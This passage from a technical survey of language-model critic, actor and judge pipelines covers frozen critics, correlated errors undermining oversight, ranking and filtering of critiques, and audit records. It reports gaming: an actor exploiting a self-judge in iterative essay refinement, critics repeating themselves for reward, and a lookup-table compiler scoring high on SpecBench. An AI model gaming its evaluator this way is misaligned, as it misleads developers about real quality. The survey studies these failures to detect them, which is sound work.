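Freezing the critic lowered all eight scores, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller actor and 6.0 for the larger one. (The paper gives 9.25 for the smaller actor, which doesn't match its own figures.) A frozen critic was better than none in five of the eight comparisons, but on ScienceWorld it was 9 to 11 points worse. The researchers suspect that the actor followed outdated advice too closely. ScienceWorld's scoring may have made this worse, since doing a main step out of order fails the whole run.

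These results don't isolate staleness, because the frozen critic was apparently never trained. ECHO's advantage could come from training the critic at all, rather than from keeping it up to date. The learning curves fit staleness better in one case, WebShop, where the version with the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. A cleaner experiment would train the critic halfway, freeze it, and compare it with one that keeps learning.

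*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* comes close to that experiment, but it tests the model that predicts rewards for critiques. The researchers trained this model first, then either froze it or kept updating it. The frozen version gradually lost accuracy as the critiques changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. The final critics differed by only 0.6 to 0.8 points on average across seven benchmarks. Updating the model too aggressively was worse than freezing it.

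ECHO's critic changed along with its actor. On WebShop, the share of critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, a second attempt raised the actor's average reward by 7.5 points with a critique and 0.2 points without one. The critic had seen the score of the first attempt, which gave it an advantage. Training with the critic took 11% to 25% longer than training without one.

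Updating the two models together keeps the critic suited to the actor, but both learn from the same score. If the score is wrong, both can learn to exploit it, as the paper acknowledges.

### The actor learns to please the judge

An actor can exploit a judge even if nobody trains either of them. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays written by people, with the same model as both actor and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a set of criteria and suggested changes, and the actor rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities later scored each version using the same criteria, and none of them saw two versions from the same series.

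With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they leveled off after one round or eventually fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores were still rising at the end.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the essays drifted toward text the model overrates because the author and judge shared the same blind spots. But another copy of the model, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, even though it should have had the same blind spots. Seeing the earlier rounds must have influenced the judge, but that can't be the whole explanation either. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw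 different numbers of earlier rounds, even when the judge saw more.

A simple curve shows how a rising score can hide falling quality. Suppose that the judge and human readers both give the first draft 6 out of 10, and that the judge's error grows as its score rises. If $S$ is the judge's score and $Q$ the true quality, the curve might be

$$Q = S - 0.25\,(S-6)^2$$

| Judge's score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
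|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 6.75 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 |

Quality peaks when the judge's score is 8. After that, each revision that raises the score makes the essay worse, and an essay that scores 10 is no better than the first draft. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer who sees only the judge's score doesn't know when to stop. With a better judge, quality peaks at a higher score. If the factor were 0.1 instead of 0.25, quality would keep rising up to a score of 10, where it would reach 8.4.

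Newer evidence comes from other settings. The critics that learned to repeat themselves got higher rewards for resemblance while their picks became less accurate, which is the falling part of the curve. The lookup-table compiler from SpecBench also got a high score that hid poor work. We can't tell from either result whether current models would still overrate their own essays. GPT-4's smaller gap suggests stronger models may be less prone to this, though they can also run for many more rounds.

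Pan and colleagues' results suggest a simple precaution for loops like theirs, which is to have a fresh copy of the judge score the finished work without seeing the conversation. This may not be enough after training, because an actor whose weights have adapted to a judge's preferences will write text that suits those preferences in any conversation. In that case, a different model or people should do the scoring.

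### The critic supplies the answer

As Polezhaev and colleagues warn, a critic may earn its reward by solving the task for the actor. Someone who only wants the right answer may not mind, but the actor's gain then reflects how well the critic solves problems and won't carry over to problems the critic can't solve, where criticism could be most valuable.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the benefit of showing a model the right answer from the benefit of showing it a critique. A 4-billion-parameter teacher lists the errors in a smaller student's wrong solution to a math problem. The student keeps its solution up to the last error and rewrites the rest using the critique and the right answer. It then trains on the rewrite so that it can solve new problems without help. The researchers varied what the student saw during the rewrite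 and measured its average accuracy on six sets of new problems.

| What the student saw | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Critique and right answer | Baseline |
| Critique only | −0.85 |
| Generic feedback only | −1.46 |
| Right answer only | −5.90 |

Seeing the critique helped students far more than seeing the answer. Students that saw only the answer did worse than those trained without any rewriting, probably because they learned to state a result without deriving it. Generic feedback worked surprisingly well. Those students apparently still restarted from the last error the teacher had found, so they benefited from the critic's judgment without reading its comments. Each figure comes from one training run, where differences below about 0.5 points could be chance. The experiment measures what the student learned but not how many of its rewrites copied the answer.

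Developers can try to remove the answer from the critique. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks any passage in a message that reveals it. Indirect hints are harder to catch. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) gives an example of feedback on a multiple-choice question that never names the right option but explains enough about the others to rule them out. On a yes-or-no question, even the verdict "incorrect" reveals the answer. Questions with open-ended answers are therefore better tests of a critic.

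A weaker critic can solve fewer problems, so it can give away fewer answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model on critiques from a weak one, and keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The check removes some critiques whose revisions were correct by luck. But a critique that contains the full solution is also relevant and useful, so the check would have to penalize solutions explicitly to remove it.

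Some critiques include the correct answer by design. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) requires the critic to restate the correct answer before explaining the error, because critics sometimes kept their own wrong answer even after being given the right one. The fair way to evaluate such critiques is on new questions, where an actor can use the explanation but not the answer.

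### Getting used to one critic's wording

An actor that trains with one critic might also learn patterns in how that critic writes, for example that a long critique usually means the actor should start again. It would then do worse with an equally good critic that writes differently. No published experiments seem to have tested an actor on reworded critiques after training it on the original wording, so the size of this problem is unknown.

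In ECHO, the share of critiques whose main point the actor addressed rose from 75% to 95% on WebShop during training. The actor may have become better at using advice in general or just more familiar with this critic, and only testing it with a different critic would show which. *ReCrit* varies the tone of its feedback because an actor that only receives objections can learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, shuffled critiques, which kept the critic's style but were no longer relevant, helped less than revising with no critique. However, that actor hadn't trained with the critic, so it couldn't have become used to the style.

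### A test protocol

A developer can check for these failures by measuring the gain in the original setup, then changing one part of the setup at a time. The gain is the revised answer's score minus the first answer's score, on tasks that neither model saw in training.

| Change | If the gain stays about the same | If the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Use an unseen critic | The actor can use advice from different sources | The actor has adapted to its old critic, or the new critic is worse |
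| Use an unseen actor | The advice is useful beyond the original actor | The advice suits the original actor, or the new one has less to gain |
| Use an unseen judge | The improvement doesn't depend on one judge's preferences | The critic or actor has learned to please the old judge |
| Paraphrase the critiques | The actor responds to their content | The actor relies on the wording, or the paraphrase lost information |
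| Mismatch critiques and answers | The advice is generic, or any critique prompts a better attempt | The actor uses advice specific to its answer |
| Remove the critic | The second attempt explains the gain | The critique contributes something |

Several of these results have two possible explanations. An actor may gain less from an unseen critic because that critic gives worse advice or because the actor has adapted to its old critic. The developer can separate these explanations by also testing a copy of the actor that never trained with a critic. Suppose the trained actor gains 8 points with the old critic and 3 with the new one, while the untrained copy gains 4 and 3. The untrained copy gains only one point less with the new critic, so the other four points of the trained actor's five-point drop are probably due to its adaptation to the old critic. The same comparison works for paraphrases.

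The choice of unseen actor determines which failure the test can detect. Testing with a later version of the same actor shows whether the critic is out of date, and testing with an actor from another family shows how closely the advice is fitted to the original actor. If the critic may be supplying answers, it is best to test with an actor that solves the tasks at least as well as the critic does, and the developer should also mask any answers in the critiques.

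The unseen judge should come from another model family and see only the finished work. People should also score a sample, since models from different families can share biases.

Whoever paraphrases the critiques should not see the task, or they might add their own advice. A claim extractor like the one in *EnGRICH* can list the claims in each critique and its paraphrase, so the developer can discard any paraphrase that changed the claims.

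Mismatching also takes care. *MetaShare* (2026) does this well in its test of whether agents learn from records of past failures. It shuffles the descriptions among the records but keeps their number, format and position, and roughly their length. The developer should also swap critiques only between two right answers or two wrong ones. Otherwise, some right answers will receive critiques that call them wrong, and the test will mix the effect of irrelevant advice with that of a false verdict.

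Asking the actor to revise its answer without a critique shows how much of the gain comes from a second attempt. If the actor trained with the critic, its answers before any critique show whether it learned to avoid the mistakes or still needs the critic to point them out.

All of this requires more test problems than many of the experiments described so far have used. Suppose two versions of the setup disagree about 15% of the problems, with one getting each of those right and the other getting it wrong. With $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

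$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{n}}$$

With 200 problems, that is 2.7 points, so a developer couldn't reliably tell whether a five-point gain had been cut in half. Detecting that drop would take nearly 1,000 problems.

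## Choosing which suggestions to pass on

A developer can collect more suggestions by running a critic several times or by adding more critics. But the actor has to read everything it receives, and a longer list usually contains more false claims, so someone has to choose which suggestions to pass on. Choosing by score alone may give the actor five suggestions that all make the same point.

### How much critics repeat themselves

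The usual way to measure repetition starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. For two critiques with vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the vectors representing two critiques is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the critiques have little in common. Three critiques of the same work form three pairs. If the pairs' similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.7.

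*SCHOLARPEER* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare systems that review research papers. Each system reviewed the same paper three times, and its diversity score was 1 minus the average similarity between the three reviews.

| Reviewer | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on past reviews | 0.01–0.02 |
| General models working alone | 0.21–0.23 |
| Systems of several agents | 0.20–0.22 |
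| General models or several agents, with web search | 0.22–0.26 |
| ScholarPeer | 0.31 |
| Human committees | 0.43 |

The fine-tuned models wrote almost the same review every time, and writing at length didn't help. One averaged 2,156 words per review and scored 0.02, while ScholarPeer, the researchers' own multi-agent system, averaged 597 words.

The human score is not quite comparable to the others, because a committee consists of different people, while the other scores come from rerunning one system. People have their own writing styles, and their reviews varied much more in length. An embedding can pick up these differences even when two reviewers make the same criticisms.

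Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, found similar repetition in critiques of 1,227 photographs from an online forum. Each photograph had critiques from three people, and each model also wrote three. The researchers report similarity instead of diversity, so here a higher number means more repetition. The human critiques averaged 0.44, and separately generated critiques from a single model averaged between 0.80 and 0.97, depending on the model and the prompt. (The 0.43 for paper reviewers and the 0.44 for photographers look alike, but on the diversity scale the photographers would score 0.56.)

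The models repeated themselves partly because they tried to cover everything. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, and mood or exposure in about 11%. With the same length limit and no list of topics to cover, every model mentioned composition in more than 97% of its critiques. Human critics also differed from one another in what they chose to mention. For one photograph of a butterfly, one person wanted more space on the left, while another wanted to crop the empty areas and add some color to the gray background.

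A critic can also give every author the same advice. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues measured this in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) by counting how often three-word sequences in the feedback on one story recurred in the feedback on others. Repetition scored 0.56 when the prompt asked for a bulleted list and named the categories to cover, but 0.38 when it asked the model to find the one problem in the story. Adding two examples to the prompt raised repetition from 0.42 to 0.49. These figures exclude feedback that simply called the story perfect. The models included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, so the exact scores may not apply to current models. But a fixed list of headings probably still encourages a critic to write something under each one.

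### Getting different suggestions

Ghiasvand and colleagues tried several ways of getting three critiques from the same model. The table shows the average similarity among the three critiques for four of the models. The human average was 0.44.

| Model | Separate requests, 50–150 words | Separate requests, 20–45 words | One request for three critiques | One request, with a different angle for each |
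|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Sending the same request again produced little variety. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5. A higher temperature would make the model's choice of words more random, but this may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu et al. (2024) in which neither a different temperature nor different prompts restored the missing variety in model-written code.

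Shorter critiques were not much more varied either. Gemma's short critiques shared even more wording with each other than its longer ones did, which suggests that the model repeated the same few points when it had less space.

Asking for three critiques at once made them more varied, probably because the model could see what it had already written. Assigning each critique an angle, such as composition, lighting or emotional impact, produced the most variety. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a critique about lighting is bound to differ from one about composition. Assigning angles also forces the critic to say something about the lighting even if the lighting is fine. The researchers did not test whether the assigned critiques were as useful as the others. A developer who assigns angles should let the critic answer that it found nothing to criticize.

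Giving critics different information may be better than giving them different instructions. ScholarPeer's agents search for related papers and then question the submission based on what they find. Goyal and colleagues suggest that its reviews vary because each run finds somewhat different papers and asks different questions. They measured how removing individual components affected the quality of the reviews but not their diversity, so this explanation is untested. Their other results show that neither search nor extra agents alone are enough to make reviews diverse. Web search added at most 0.04 to the diversity scores of the systems they tested with and without it, and the other multi-agent systems produced reviews no more varied than those of single models.

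Adding more critics can also stop helping quite soon. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) had small models solve arithmetic problems while copies of the same model examined what would follow if a particular step were wrong. The table shows how often at least one copy identified the first incorrect step, along with the gains for Llama-3.2-1B after training on the results.

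| Critics | First error located | If critics were independent | Gain in accuracy after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 74% | 82% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 69% | 93% | 0.9 |

The third column assumes that each critic has a 58% chance of finding the error, regardless of what the others find. At least one of two critics would then find it $1 - 0.42^2 = 82\%$ of the time. The real pair found it less often, as one would expect from two copies of a model that tend to overlook the same things.

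The drop from 74% to 69% must be due to chance or to the critics in the group of three doing worse individually. The measure only requires one critic to find the error, so a third critic can't hide an error the first two found. Parab gives no sample size for these rates, so two critics may not be the best number even for this task. The smaller gain in accuracy is easier to explain, because three critics disagreed with each other in 68% of cases, compared with 41% for two, and Parab describes much of the extra disagreement as contradictory or unproductive.

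### Why different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can share blind spots. Using a critic from another company helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose among the three wrong answers at random.

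On a second set of questions, where chance alone would produce 13% agreement, agreement averaged 42%. Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed about 7 points more often, so most of the overlap remained between models from different companies. Different company names also don't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

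More accurate models had more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

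Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose that both get 80% of four-option questions right. They would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, and a third of those wrong answers would match by chance, which makes $c_{\text{exp}}$ about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, then

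$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} = 0.42$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

A developer could calculate this for an actor and several possible critics, using tasks with known answers, and favor a capable critic with a low value. In a related experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. The experiment tested labels, not critiques, but in both cases one model can help another only by providing something the other lacks.

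Panels of judges show how much independent information several models add. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. The next table applies the formula to panels of other sizes.

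| Judges | All from one family | All from different families |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Any number | At most 1.9 | At most 2.9 |

Three judges from different families are therefore about as useful as 21 from the same family. Adding judges can still help a little, and the panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any single member.

A developer can collect everything that several critics find, rather than taking a vote as with judges. A second critic is therefore useful if it notices one serious problem that the first missed, even if the two agree about everything else. But adding more critics won't reveal a problem that every available model overlooks.

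### Ranking with a penalty for similarity

Once a developer has a pool of suggestions, the next step is to score them. A simple score multiplies three estimates, each between 0 and 1:

$$s = p \times v \times f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the suggestion is correct, $v$ is the severity of the problem and $f$ is the probability that the actor can carry out the change. A trivial complaint that is almost certainly correct might score $0.95 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$, while a less certain warning about a serious flaw might score $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.43$.

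A suggestion can be correct without addressing the most important problem. Rashkin and colleagues damaged short stories by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the text into German and back ten times, then asked models for feedback. Human annotators judged that most of the suggestions would improve the stories, but the models often missed the biggest problem and commented on smaller ones. A filter that checked only correctness would have let most of that feedback through.

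The feasibility estimate addresses advice that the actor can carry out only in part, like the ambitious critique of the martial-arts story. The estimate must be specific to the actor and may need updating when the actor changes.

If a judge model supplies these estimates, it may favor suggestions from models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. It is safer to have a model from another family score the suggestions and to check its scores against cases with known answers.

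Sorting by score doesn't prevent repetition. Maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search, does this by subtracting a penalty for similarity. It first picks the suggestion with the highest score. At each later step, it picks the suggestion $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda s_i - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in C}\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where $C$ is the set of suggestions already chosen and $\lambda$ is the weight on the score. The penalty depends only on the most similar suggestion in that set.

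Suppose three critics comment on the `/safedir` function. Suggestion A is to compare whole directory names with `commonpath`. Suggestion B is to replace the prefix check with one that compares directories, which is nearly the same as A. Suggestion C is to resolve symbolic links first. The table uses invented scores and similarities, with $\lambda = 0.7$.

| Suggestion | Score | Similarity to A | Value after choosing A |
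|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.36 |

Sorting by score alone would choose A and B, which together fix only one of the two vulnerabilities. With the penalty, C comes second, so the actor receives suggestions for fixing both. B and C tie for second when the weight $\lambda$ is 0.75, and B takes second place at any higher value.

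The result also depends on measuring similarity accurately. A and C both concern paths in the same line of code, so an embedding model might easily score their similarity at 0.9 instead of 0.2. C's value would then fall to 0.15, and the duplicate would be chosen after all. Ghiasvand and colleagues found that embedding similarity is a poor measure of a critique's substance. When they gave models the wrong photograph with the right title and description, the models' critiques still scored around 0.5 for similarity to human critiques of the right photograph, compared with about 0.6 when the models saw the right one.

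For code, it is better to check whether one change makes the other unnecessary. A developer can apply A and then run a test that follows a symbolic link out of `/safedir`. If the test still fails, C is not a duplicate, even if its wording is similar. For writing, a model can compare the changes that two suggestions would make to the text. It should also look for contradictions, since an actor told to shorten a scene and add dialogue to it needs to know which matters more.

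The penalty can favor false suggestions, because they are often unlike anything else on the list. Suppose D is CriticGPT's exaggerated warning about read-only mode, with a score of 0.30 and a similarity to A of 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, D's value is 0.195 and it stays behind B. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, D's value is 0.125 and B's is −0.05, so D moves ahead. Leaving out B is harmless, but passing on D would waste the actor's time or lead it to change a correct line. The developer should therefore remove suggestions that are probably false before ranking the rest, and should stop when the next suggestion isn't worth reading, even if there is room for more.

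OpenAI's Force Sampling Beam Search has no such penalty, so two highlights that make the same point can both earn its bonus.

If two critics independently report the same flaw, it is more likely to be real, so a developer can raise $p$ before merging the duplicate reports. How much to raise it depends on how independent the critics are. By the formula for judges, three agreeing models from one family count as roughly one and a half independent opinions.

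### Requiring evidence

An estimate of whether a suggestion is correct may itself be wrong. Where possible, it is better to require evidence and discard suggestions that lack it. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, did this for criticisms of statistical models, which describe how a set of data might have arisen. A language model proposes the criticisms, but a statistical test decides which ones count:

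1. The critic reads a description of the data and the code of the statistical model. It doesn't see the data.
2. It writes a short Python function, called a test statistic, that reduces a dataset to one number. For measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, it might calculate how much more the readings vary in basements than on the first floor.
3. The system generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and calculates the number for each one.
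4. It calculates the same number for the real data and counts how many artificial datasets reach or exceed it.
5. It adjusts the result for the number of criticisms tested and keeps only the criticisms that still pass.

If $T$ is the test statistic, $Y$ the real data and $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ the artificial datasets, step 4 gives the p-value

$$p = \frac{\text{number of datasets with } T(Y_i) \ge T(Y)}{m}$$

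A small p-value means that the statistical model would rarely produce data that resemble the real data on the measure the critic chose.

The adjustment in step 5 matters because a critic that makes enough claims will eventually get a small p-value by luck. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. CriticAL uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a critic that makes more claims needs stronger evidence for each one. For example, if three out of 1,000 artificial datasets reach the real value, the p-value is 0.003. The criticism passes if it is one of ten, because the adjusted p-value is 0.03, but fails if it is one of 24, because the adjusted p-value is 0.072.

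To measure false positives, Li and colleagues generated datasets from the statistical model under review, so there was nothing to criticize. They also generated datasets from a different model, so there was a real flaw to find. CriticAL proposed 24 criticisms in each run. When the model was sound, the share of runs with at least one surviving criticism closely followed the threshold, as it should. When the model was flawed, CriticAL found more of the flaws than a standard check of the mean and variance with the same false-positive rate. Each setup had only 20 copies, so the false-positive rates are approximate.

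In another experiment, radon levels depended on the floor and on uranium in the soil, but the initial statistical model left out the floor. The researchers also added two irrelevant variables as distractions. CriticAL reduced 20 criticisms to five. Four correctly stated that radon varied by floor. The fifth correctly stated that the statistical model failed to capture the range of radon levels, but it didn't explain why, and the AI model revising the code responded by adding variables indiscriminately. A suggestion can be true and well supported but too vague to help. An ordinary critic without the test often led the reviser to add every available variable.

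CriticAL's criticisms also helped with real data, leading to revisions that beat the original model by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit because the researchers kept the best of several revisions.

The same principle applies to other tasks where a critic can produce something to check. A critic that reports a bug can include a test that fails on the current code, and one that says a research paper ignores earlier work can name that work. In the `/safedir` example, the critic would be able to write a failing test for both real vulnerabilities, but probably not for the warning about read-only mode. No such check exists for the claim that a story's ending is weak.

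With enough data, a statistical test can detect a discrepancy too small to matter, so a developer still has to score how serious each discrepancy is. A strict test can also reject true criticisms, particularly when the evidence is limited or the critic has made many other claims.

### Limits on calls, suggestions and length

After ranking suggestions, a developer still needs to decide how many to allow. Anthropic's advisor tool has settings to limit calls and length. The call limit applies to one turn, which can include many steps and several requests to Anthropic's servers. Once the actor has used all its calls, it gets no more advice in that turn. To limit calls over a whole conversation, a developer has to count them and remove the tool when the count reaches the limit.

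If calls to the critic are limited, an actor that gets stuck can use them all before the final review that Anthropic recommends for difficult tasks, which can be the most valuable call. A developer could reserve one call for the end, or give the actor a new allowance after it has run its tests.

To keep the advice short, Anthropic suggests adding a line to the user's message that addresses the advisor directly and asks for fewer than 80 words. In its tests, this worked much more reliably than describing the limit to the actor in the third person. The advisor can still exceed the limit, so Anthropic recommends asking for about 80% of the true maximum.

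A firmer limit caps the total number of tokens the advisor can generate, including its private reasoning. Anthropic tested two caps on a hard reasoning benchmark, with 40 trials for each setting:

| Cap (tokens) | Average output (tokens) | Calls cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 4,200–5,900 | – |
| 2,048 | About 630–840 | About 0% |
| 1,024 | About 370–480 | About 10% |

The cap of 2,048 tokens reduced output about sevenfold, to an average far below the cap. It cut off almost no advice, because the server gives the advisor its remaining token count and the advisor adjusts its response. The advisor presumably did much less reasoning as well as less writing, which could affect the quality of its advice.

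Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but 40 trials per setting can reveal only a large loss. If the actor solves about half the problems and the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between two settings is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} = 0.11$$

A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 22 percentage points in each direction, so a real loss of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Detecting a five-point loss reliably would take nearly 1,600 independent trials per setting, though running every setting on the same problems would narrow the interval. Anthropic says that the differences were within the noise and advises developers to test the cap on their own tasks.

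The same applies to the near-zero rate of cut-off calls. If a cap cut off 5% of calls, a sample of 40 would still contain none about 13% of the time. When the advisor reaches the cap, the response includes a notice to the actor that the advice is incomplete, but the notice doesn't identify what is missing. A critic should therefore list problems from most to least serious, so that a cutoff removes the least important advice.

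Anthropic's settings limit calls and tokens but not the number of suggestions. A developer can set a maximum in the prompt or shorten the list after ranking. Shortening it afterward uses more tokens because the critic writes every suggestion, but it lets the developer compare them before discarding any. Asking for only the three most important points relies on the critic to judge importance, which was the weak point in the experiment with damaged stories.

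### Serious warnings that filters remove

All these filters work best for common problems, since developers tune them on cases they have seen often. A rare but serious problem may have little supporting evidence, be reported by only one critic, and come up after that critic has used up its allowance.

Requiring critics to agree is particularly risky. Suppose three critics each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a rare security flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, but the chance that at least two do is only 10%. A rule that passes on only what at least two critics report would discard most of the warnings that the extra critics were added to provide. It would also easily let through a false belief that all three critics share.

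Multiplying truth, severity and feasibility can also hide a serious warning. If the actor can't fix a problem, the feasibility score is zero and so is the product, however severe the problem is. Such a warning should go to a person instead of the actor.

In production code review, a team may judge an AI reviewer by the share of its comments that lead to changes, a figure OpenAI reports for its own reviewer. A team that tries to raise this share may filter out the wrong comments.

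Suppose a reviewer posts 100 comments in a week. Eighty concern minor issues, and developers act on 48 of them. The other 20 warn of possible data loss, and four turn out to be right.

| Filter | Comments posted | Comments acted on | Share acted on | Data-loss bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52 | 52% | 4 |
| Remove data-loss warnings | 80 | 48 | 60% | 0 |

The filter raises the share by eight points and lets four serious bugs through. A team that measured only the share would count this as an improvement. Merging duplicates can also distort the share, because ten copies of one useful comment count as ten successes before merging and as one afterwards.

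If a filter removes the only comment about a dangerous line, developers lose that warning, and the remaining comments may also draw their attention away from the line. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers concentrated on the lines a review mentioned.

A developer can reduce this risk by giving severe warnings a lower threshold for $p$ and their own allowance, so that they don't compete with comments about style. Before the actor deletes data or sends a payment, even an unlikely warning may justify a quick test or a question to the user. The developer still has to limit these warnings, or a critic could get any suggestion through by calling it severe.

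It also helps to check what the filters discard. Random samples are inefficient for this because if one in 200 discarded suggestions is serious, a person would have to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Reading the discarded suggestions with the highest severity estimates first should take less time, as long as those estimates are reasonably accurate. Developers can also insert known serious bugs and run the critic with each filter switched on and off. If the critic reports an inserted bug but the warning doesn't reach the actor, developers can compare the runs to find which filter to change.

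## Recording advice so that a person can audit it

Suppose the `/safedir` function goes into production and someone uses a symbolic link to read a private file. An auditor would want to know whether any critic had warned about links, whether the warning reached the actor, and why the flaw stayed in the code. The auditor can't answer these questions from the finished code or from a log that contains only the advice the actor received.

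An advice record is the stored account of what critics suggested and what happened to each suggestion. Its fields follow from the auditor's questions:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did the critic suggest? | The full critique, divided into numbered suggestions |
| On what evidence? | The version of the work the critic read, whatever else it saw, and any test or source it cited |
| Which critic was it? | The exact model version, its instructions and its settings |
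| What did the filter remove? | Each suggestion's score and rank, and the reason for withholding it or merging it with another |
| What did the actor do? | Its response to each suggestion, its stated reason and the resulting change |
| Did the advice change the outcome? | Test results before and after, and the results of any reruns without the advice |

The record has to include the exact model version because the same product name can refer to different models over time. In Claude Code, a user can set the advisor to "opus", and according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, that setting moves to newer versions as they are released. A record that lists only "opus" might not identify the model a year later.

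The next table shows an invented record for the `/safedir` function, using the four suggestions and scores from the ranking example. A real record would also give the time, the task, and the versions of the code, actor, critics and filter.

| Field | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Compare whole directory names with `commonpath` | Replace the prefix check with one that compares directories | Resolve symbolic links first | Avoid read-only mode |
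| Critic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence | A failing test that requests `/safedir-old/keys.txt` | A quotation of the line | A quotation of the line | None |
| Severity | High | High | High | Low |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rank before filtering | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Filter's decision | Passed on | Merged into A | Passed on | Withheld as probably false |
| Actor's response | Accepted | Never saw it | Refused because all tests pass | Never saw it |
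| Change | Prefix check replaced | – | None | – |
| Result | The `/safedir-old` test now passes | – | No test follows a link | – |

The record shows that critic 3 found the flaw and the filter forwarded the warning, but the actor wrongly refused it because the tests had passed, even though none of those tests followed a link. Without the refused suggestions in the record, the auditor might have concluded that every critic had missed the problem and looked for a better critic. The remedy is to change how the actor weighs advice, or to require a test before it refuses a severe warning.

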